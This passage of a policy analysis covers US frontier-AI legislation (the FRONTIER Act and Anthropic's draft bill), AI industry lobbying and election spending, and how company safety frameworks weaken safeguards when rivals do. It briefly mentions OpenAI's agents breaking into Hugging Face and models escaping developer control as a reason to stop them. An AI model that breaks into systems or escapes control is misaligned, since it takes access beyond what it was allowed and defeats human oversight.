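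The draft was less clear about what would happen after a bad assessment. CAISI could have penalised a developer that hired no auditor or withheld its records. But a developer that met both duties might have been free to ignore the auditor's recommendations.

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets "applicable safety or capability thresholds". A state that set a limit on acceptable risk before release would therefore have been regulating an activity that Congress had reserved. The draft contained no federal limit to replace the state's.

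Careful wording probably would not have saved such a state law. Bullock expects courts to ask what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the court held that the ban was in effect a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A state might similarly ban the sale of models with more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If a developer could comply only by training its models differently, a court would probably strike down the ban, despite the draft's exemption for "post-deployment activities".

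Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written", mainly because of the state laws it would prevent from 2027 through 2029. He thought it reasonable for Congress to replace state disclosure and audit laws with federal equivalents. He objected to displacing a much broader and vaguer category of state laws, including parts of Texas and Colorado law that have little to do with catastrophes.

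Others wanted the federal plan to do more. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". A commission of House Democrats said it did not meet "the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that few other bills in Congress were more ambitious. Bullock's point is a reason to improve the draft, but it doesn't show that the draft was better than leaving the states free to act.

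### The FRONTIER Act's test for acceptable risk

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. They narrowed the preemption, removed its three-year limit and added a power to stop a model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk more directly than any of the companies' proposals. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and magnitude of both.

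The bill therefore combines probability with severity, as a risk threshold does, but sets no fixed limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 50,000 people, which is 5 expected deaths a year. This risk would be acceptable under the bill if the model's only benefit were medical research that saved 20 lives a year, but not if the research saved only 2.

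This approach makes explicit the tradeoff that Koessler and colleagues consider central to choosing a risk threshold. However, the estimate of benefits is as uncertain as the estimate of risk, and a developer has a motive to overstate the benefits. The people who benefit from a model may also differ from those it endangers.

A less obvious problem is that the test compares total benefits with total risk. A model might be worth $50 billion a year to society but create $10 billion a year in expected catastrophic damage, which a $20 million safeguard would halve. A developer that left out the safeguard would be plainly negligent under the Learned Hand formula, since it costs far less than the $5 billion of expected harm it prevents. But the safeguard would not be necessary under the FRONTIER Act's definition, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk. Congress could correct this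 by also requiring every precaution that is worth its cost.

Licensed verification organisations would apply the test, but only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. That is probably about five companies. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license an organisation only after finding that its methods could ensure an acceptable level of risk. The official could revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to fall short. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

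Under this plan, Congress would define the test in words, private organisations would apply it and the government would ratify their methods. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Each framework would have to identify the "risk thresholds" its developer uses, the bill's term for what are really capability thresholds. The Under Secretary might be able to require companies to state probabilities, but the bill doesn't explicitly authorise this.

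### How the Commerce Department could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
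- A final order needs the full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

The developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

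The bill uses California's minimum harm for a catastrophe and likewise specifies no probability, since the risk only has to be "foreseeable and material". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the disaster to be years away. A judge might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the disaster to be close.

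How the power is used would also depend heavily on who holds it. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would have no duty to act. Smaller frontier developers would be subject to the same emergency orders but would not have to hire such an organisation, so the notification requirement would not cover them. Commenting on the earlier draft, Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, so the evaluators' supervisor would owe the job to the person who decides whether to act on their warnings.

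The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the Act would probably also preempt the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. The preempted subjects do not include a state's power to halt a dangerous model, so a state might still be able to enact something like the deployment ban in the first RAISE Act.

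### The companies' positions on the FRONTIER Act

In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane backed "parts of" the bill at a roundtable with lawmakers, in particular the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI had already proposed one in its June blueprint, so the new development was its support for an actual bill.

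Endorsing the audits commits OpenAI to little more than it had already offered. The emergency power is a better test, because the blueprint said the government should not approve or block releases. Lehane's support for parts of the bill does not show whether OpenAI would now accept that power.

Google's position on the FRONTIER Act is unclear. In March 2025 it asked for preemption, which the bill would partly grant. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body whose tests models would eventually have to pass before release. The bill would not create such a body.

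Anthropic had meanwhile begun offering congressional offices a text of its own.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, citing three people who knew of the effort. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The framework, from June 2026, would let an agency halt new releases.

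Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

An independent evaluator that found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department would then have to present its own evidence to a federal judge in Washington. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), no other federal department, agency or office could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

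The table compares the draft with Anthropic's own framework and with the FRONTIER Act.

| Clause | Anthropic's framework (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for stopping a model | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm", or a missing report or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm minimum | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk |
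| Causes covered | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; escape from control |
| Who stops it | An agency, possibly through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to later review |
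| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing and random assignment suggested | Self-certified and registered; the developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Licensed, with rules on conflicts of interest |
| State laws displaced | Only those on functions that an equally strong federal law covers | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; state orders suspending a model | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
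| Power to update safety standards | Agency rules possible | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | The Under Secretary writes and revises rules for frameworks and evaluators |

The change from "significant" to "imminent" could decide many cases. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 1 in 50 chance each year that a model will help someone release an engineered virus, but knows of nobody planning to do so. Under the June framework, the evaluator could call the risk significant, and the agency could stop the developer's next release. Under the October draft, the developer could tell the judge that no attack was about to happen, and might well win. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could argue that the risk was present even if no attack was under way.

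Anthropic also dropped automated research from the dangers that can justify blocking a model, although the draft covers it elsewhere. Neither of Anthropic's texts covers chemical weapons. If a model were about to help someone kill 200 people with a nerve agent, the Secretary could stop it under the FRONTIER Act, but a court could not under Anthropic's draft unless the case also involved one of the three listed causes.

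The draft would give the government more freedom than the June framework in one respect. Under the framework's "cabined discretion" option, an agency could act only on a violation such as an adverse finding by the developer or its evaluator. The draft appears to let the Commerce Department bring its own evidence, so the department could go to court over a danger that intelligence officials knew about but the evaluator had missed.

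Anthropic's June framework also relied on a court, but in emergencies it let the agency act before the court ruled. The FRONTIER Act, which lets the government act first and defend its order afterwards, is closer to that emergency exception than Anthropic's own bill is.

In June, Anthropic said that a federal law should override state laws only if it is as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft seems to fail that test because it leaves out one of those measures, the power to halt releases before a disaster is imminent.

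### The objections

Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. He thinks its provisions on companies' security, containment failures and automated research are better, but that its weak evaluators and the obstacles to blocking a model outweigh these improvements.

Bullock made the same objection to the draft's evaluators as he had to Illinois's auditors. The evaluators could certify themselves, so he expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on fees that depend on results would not prevent this, because an evaluator paid, for example, $2 million whatever it concluded could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

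That weakness would also matter in court. The Commerce Department would rely on evaluators for much of what it knew about a model, and if it had poor information, it would struggle to prove an imminent risk to a judge who did not have to defer to it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The imbalance is only partial, because the court would already have considered the danger when it decided whether the risk was imminent. But the clause implies that proving the danger might not be enough. A judge could find an imminent risk to more than 50 lives and still refuse the order because the model was too useful. The judge would in effect be deciding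 how much risk was acceptable, without a figure from Congress.

Calvin also thinks the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict the development of frontier models. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. At present, a state attorney general can ask a court for a suspension under general laws, such as public nuisance law. Nobody knows how a court would respond, so this power may have little effect, but the draft would remove it without giving the Commerce Department a power that is easy to use.

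Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as next year, and Congress rarely revises a technical law that quickly. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law that displaces state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

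### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino responded to the critics a few days after the leak, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced and criticised. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see how the framework might look as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few of them.

Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", according to Hashim. He promised a revision to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft preserved liability under state common law. Preserving liability does not answer Calvin's complaint, which was about orders to prevent a disaster, because liability usually compensates people after one has happened.

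Cimino defended preemption itself by comparing it with federal law on nuclear safety. The comparison weakens the case for the draft, because Congress gave nuclear safety to a federal regulator that licenses plants and sets its own safety goals. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would do neither for AI models. Cimino made a better, practical argument that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law that leaves state rules in place, so a company that wants federal legislation has to offer them something.

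Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the draft to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz replied that frontier AI, unlike those ordinary dangers, could cause irreversible disasters. He added that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. That law also sets no minimum number of deaths, so a serious danger to one worker can be enough.

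Mowshowitz would let officials take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He accepts that they might abuse this power or threaten to use it, but notes that the government already acted this way in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. A formal procedure with quick judicial review would at least be more predictable.

Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, Anthropic's bill might not prevent a repeat of the June order, even though it bars every other agency from suspending a model, because officials could say they were only restricting foreign access. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It would make the Secretary's orders the only federal means of restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but the government could claim to be acting on other grounds.

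Cimino said Anthropic had taken the harm minimum directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. The figures match, but California's SB 53 uses them to help define which dangers a company must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine which dangers a court may prevent. A figure that is too high therefore does more damage in Anthropic's draft. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act.

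Mowshowitz thinks such figures were always a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He argues that the political balance has shifted since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in also shows why a law has to distinguish harm from risk. A model that escapes its developer may do little damage the first time, but the escape is evidence about what it could do next.

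It is not entirely clear why Anthropic circulated a bill that was weaker than its public framework on several points, when a bill that was stronger on blocking and evaluation was already before the House. Hashim and Mowshowitz both think the company was protecting itself against a hostile government, and Hashim thinks its business interests also played a part. Cimino says the draft left things out partly because some of Anthropic's ideas were too new to put into law. Mowshowitz accepts that a bill a company circulates need not contain everything it wants, but considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a template.

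Stanciuc reported on October 20 that Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption wording. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text since.

### Other proposals in Congress

The Senate has its own draft, from the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. As majority leader, Thune largely controls which bills reach a vote. Any Senate bill would have to be reconciled with the House's version. When Anthropic published its framework in June, The Next Web reported that Congress was also negotiating a deal to trade preemption of state AI laws for online safety legislation. Such a deal could override state limits on catastrophic risk in return for protections against different harms.

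Bullock considers two earlier bills exceptions to Congress's generally timid record. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced model. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. That protection is especially useful while no law sets a risk threshold, because a company can legally take a very large risk. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

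Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the strictest limit. According to TechSpot, the bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would ban superintelligent AI and punish developers who break the rules with up to 20 years in prison. Reason reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. These red lines depend on what a system can do, so a developer could not avoid them by showing that its safeguards made a catastrophe very unlikely. By contrast, President Trump's Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities is a voluntary pact that, according to TechSpot, relies largely on the companies policing themselves.

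None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative record from September, shows no action on that bill after the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

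## Political spending and the companies' own safety policies

Anthropic has given company money to a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, while OpenAI's president has personally funded a group that campaigns for lighter rules. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to weaken safeguards if a rival goes without them, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Political spending and safeguards both require companies to give something up, so they are better evidence of sincerity than speeches, though each has more than one possible explanation.

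### Federal lobbying

Google and Microsoft still outspend OpenAI and Anthropic on lobbying the US government, but the younger companies are catching up. The 2026 figures below come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The 2025 figures are estimates based on the growth it describes.

| Company | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
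|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | About $1.2 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | Just over $1.1 million | $2.22 million |

Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, the first year it lobbied, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $2.28 million in the second half of 2025, and its total for the first half of 2026 was about the same as for all of 2025.

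Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

These totals do not show whether a company lobbied for stricter or weaker rules. Federal disclosure reports list the subjects of lobbying, which include data centres and government contracts as well as safety, but not what the company asked for. The sums are also small for companies of this size. Transformer reported in May that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion. At that rate, six months of lobbying cost it about 0.015% of its revenue.

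Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The election spending shows this is an exaggeration.

### The 2026 elections

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated, each with one arm supporting Republicans and one supporting Democrats.

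Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its largest donors include Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

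Two days after the November election, Stan reported that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) put the crypto and AI industries' combined spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and wealthy individuals to political groups before the election. Some of that money was still unspent. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reported that Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, also still had most of its money in September.

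Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Stan later put the spending on Bores slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million by Leading the Future against him and about $15 million by Public First in support. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters wanted lighter regulation.

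Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported the South Carolina Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost. Public First had mixed results with candidates from both parties. It spent $960,000 supporting an Alabama Republican who won his primary but lost in November, and $600,000 opposing a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

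### Whose money it was

An executive's donation is evidence of what the executive wants, which may differ from what the company wants. The table separates the main donations by source.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million in two gifts |
| Dario Amodei, personally | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties | Up to $5,000 per person per year |
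| Greg and Anna Brockman, personally | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future | Over $200,000 pledged |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each |

AnthroPAC is named after Anthropic, but its money comes from voluntary employee contributions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Google does not appear among the main donors to either network.

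OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its president Greg Brockman's donation to the super PAC Leading the Future. In June 2026 it wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ten days later, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused. He said he had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had announced a second $25 million donation. The Guardrails Alliance credited the change to pressure from inside and outside the company.

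OpenAI and the network are not fully separate. Transformer reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". The network's goals also overlapped with OpenAI's, since the company had asked the White House for preemption in March 2025.

OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it, but Leading the Future later spent $8.1 million against one of the act's authors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. His gift to the group is therefore good evidence that he wanted lighter or more uniform regulation in 2025, but weaker evidence of what the company wanted by mid-2026.

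Anthropic's $40 million is company money, so it is more direct evidence. It is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Spending that much is hard to reconcile with the theory that the company's calls for regulation are just talk, even though it would take in $40 million in less than eight hours at its May revenue rate.

It isn't clear how much of this money could reach a campaign. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donations on elections, but doesn't say whether the condition covered both gifts. The second gift, of $20 million, came in late July, after the Bores primary. According to Earle, Public First Action gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Bores. If the first gift carried the same condition, that $3 million had to come from other donors. Even so, a donation reserved for advocacy can free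 up other money for campaigning.

If Anthropic had any influence over the support for Bores, that support is some evidence about its motives. Bores's first version of the RAISE Act included a deployment ban, and Anthropic never endorsed that version. A company that only wanted to write its own rules would have little reason to help elect someone who had proposed stricter ones. But the donations could also reflect a wish to burden rivals. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

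Secrecy makes both sides' motives harder to judge. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the safety groups for using nonprofits that need not name their donors, even though the AI safety movement wants AI companies to disclose more. Leading the Future names its donors, but in May 2026 the watchdog Campaign Legal Center accused two of its committees of hiding how they spent the money by routing payments through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

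### Safeguards that depend on rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks used, or appeared to use, rivals' models as a baseline for judging risk. A company using this baseline can argue that strong safeguards on its own model protect almost nobody if an equally capable model is already available with weak safeguards.

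As of October 2025, the three companies had different versions of this clause:

- Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI could lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released or developed such a model, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.
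- Google DeepMind could lower its recommended security against theft for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

Of the three, only Anthropic's clause linked weaker safeguards to a call for regulation, so a public appeal to government could have accompanied a decision by Anthropic to take more risk. OpenAI's clause set a firmer limit because it required the company to stay safer than the rival, which Anthropic's did not. OpenAI's duty to announce any change is some evidence of good faith, since a company that only wanted an excuse to weaken its safeguards would probably have left it out.

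Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would reach the threshold.

To use such a clause responsibly, a company would have to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could know this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed a threshold, and companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

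The company would also have to show that weakening its safeguards would not raise the total risk. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to misuse each of three equally capable models, and each developer blocks 99% of them, so 30 attempts succeed. One developer then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 90%, which raises the total to 120. The other two respond by lowering their rates to 91% and 92%. Both are still safer than the first, but the total is now 270, and they account for most of the increase.

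The companies' argument would work if every criminal switched to the weakest model as soon as it appeared. All 3,000 attempts would then go to that model, 300 would succeed, and the other developers' safeguards would make no difference. But criminals may not know which model is weakest, or may find a familiar one easier to use. They may also do more damage by combining two models than by using either alone.

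The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, regardless of what rivals do. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to about 2%.

Standards can also slip in stages, a problem the Frontier Model Forum called "risk creep". If a new rival in the example blocks only 80% of attempts, the others can weaken their safeguards again. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it is especially plausible if no regulator is monitoring total risk. They note that it is hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

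Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues compare the companies to asbestos mines. If a worker was exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease, each mine could say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy previously set strong future safeguards by default, which the company could lower if rivals did not match them. Version 3 sets weaker safeguards by default, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

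| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | Anthropic makes no such general promise |
| Theft by states | Anthropic would adopt security against it at a later capability level | Anthropic recommends this security to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic recommends a similar argument to all developers, once a model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
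| Future safeguards | Anthropic specified them for two levels beyond its current models | Anthropic specifies them for one level |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists further goals, but they are not binding.

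Anthropic gave politics as one of its reasons for changing its safety policy. It wrote that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It said its old policy had become unworkable because of the combination of this "anti-regulatory political climate", ambiguous test results and safeguards that no company could provide alone. It could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

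The complaint that governments are slow was fair about Congress but is less convincing about the states. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it had fully supported California's SB 1047 in 2024.

### Candour or a lower standard

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it could not provide the safeguards it had promised. It could pause and fall behind, which it believed would be worse for safety. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause to go ahead, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

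On this reading, Anthropic was candid about what one company can do. A promise it would not have kept protects nobody and may mislead officials into thinking a law is less urgent.

The less generous reading is that Anthropic used the absence of a law to justify a lower standard. A company that can't make a model safe enough can still decide not to build it. Under the old promise, releasing an unsafe model would also have damaged Anthropic's reputation more. Williams and Freund expect that Anthropic would face much less scrutiny if it admitted an unacceptable danger in a risk report but defended the release. They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was binding.

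Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the levels at which the hardest promises would have applied. A candid company would do that to avoid breaking its word, but so would a company that wanted to escape the burden of those promises. The timing therefore does not show which motive Anthropic had.

The promises Anthropic could have made but did not are better evidence. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval for every model above a certain capability level. Neither would have burdened Anthropic much or depended on rivals or Congress. The absence of such promises suggests that Anthropic wanted more freedom than the collective-action problem alone can explain, though it does not show that the problem was a pretext.

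Version 3 could also affect other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will cite it to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind had fewer commitments to withdraw, because it already presented many of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry.

In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was lobbying too little for a law that binds everyone. Since then, the company has proposed giving government the power to halt releases, backed independent evaluations in Massachusetts and given Public First Action another $20 million. Its weaker October draft bill is harder to reconcile with the view that the company is being candid.
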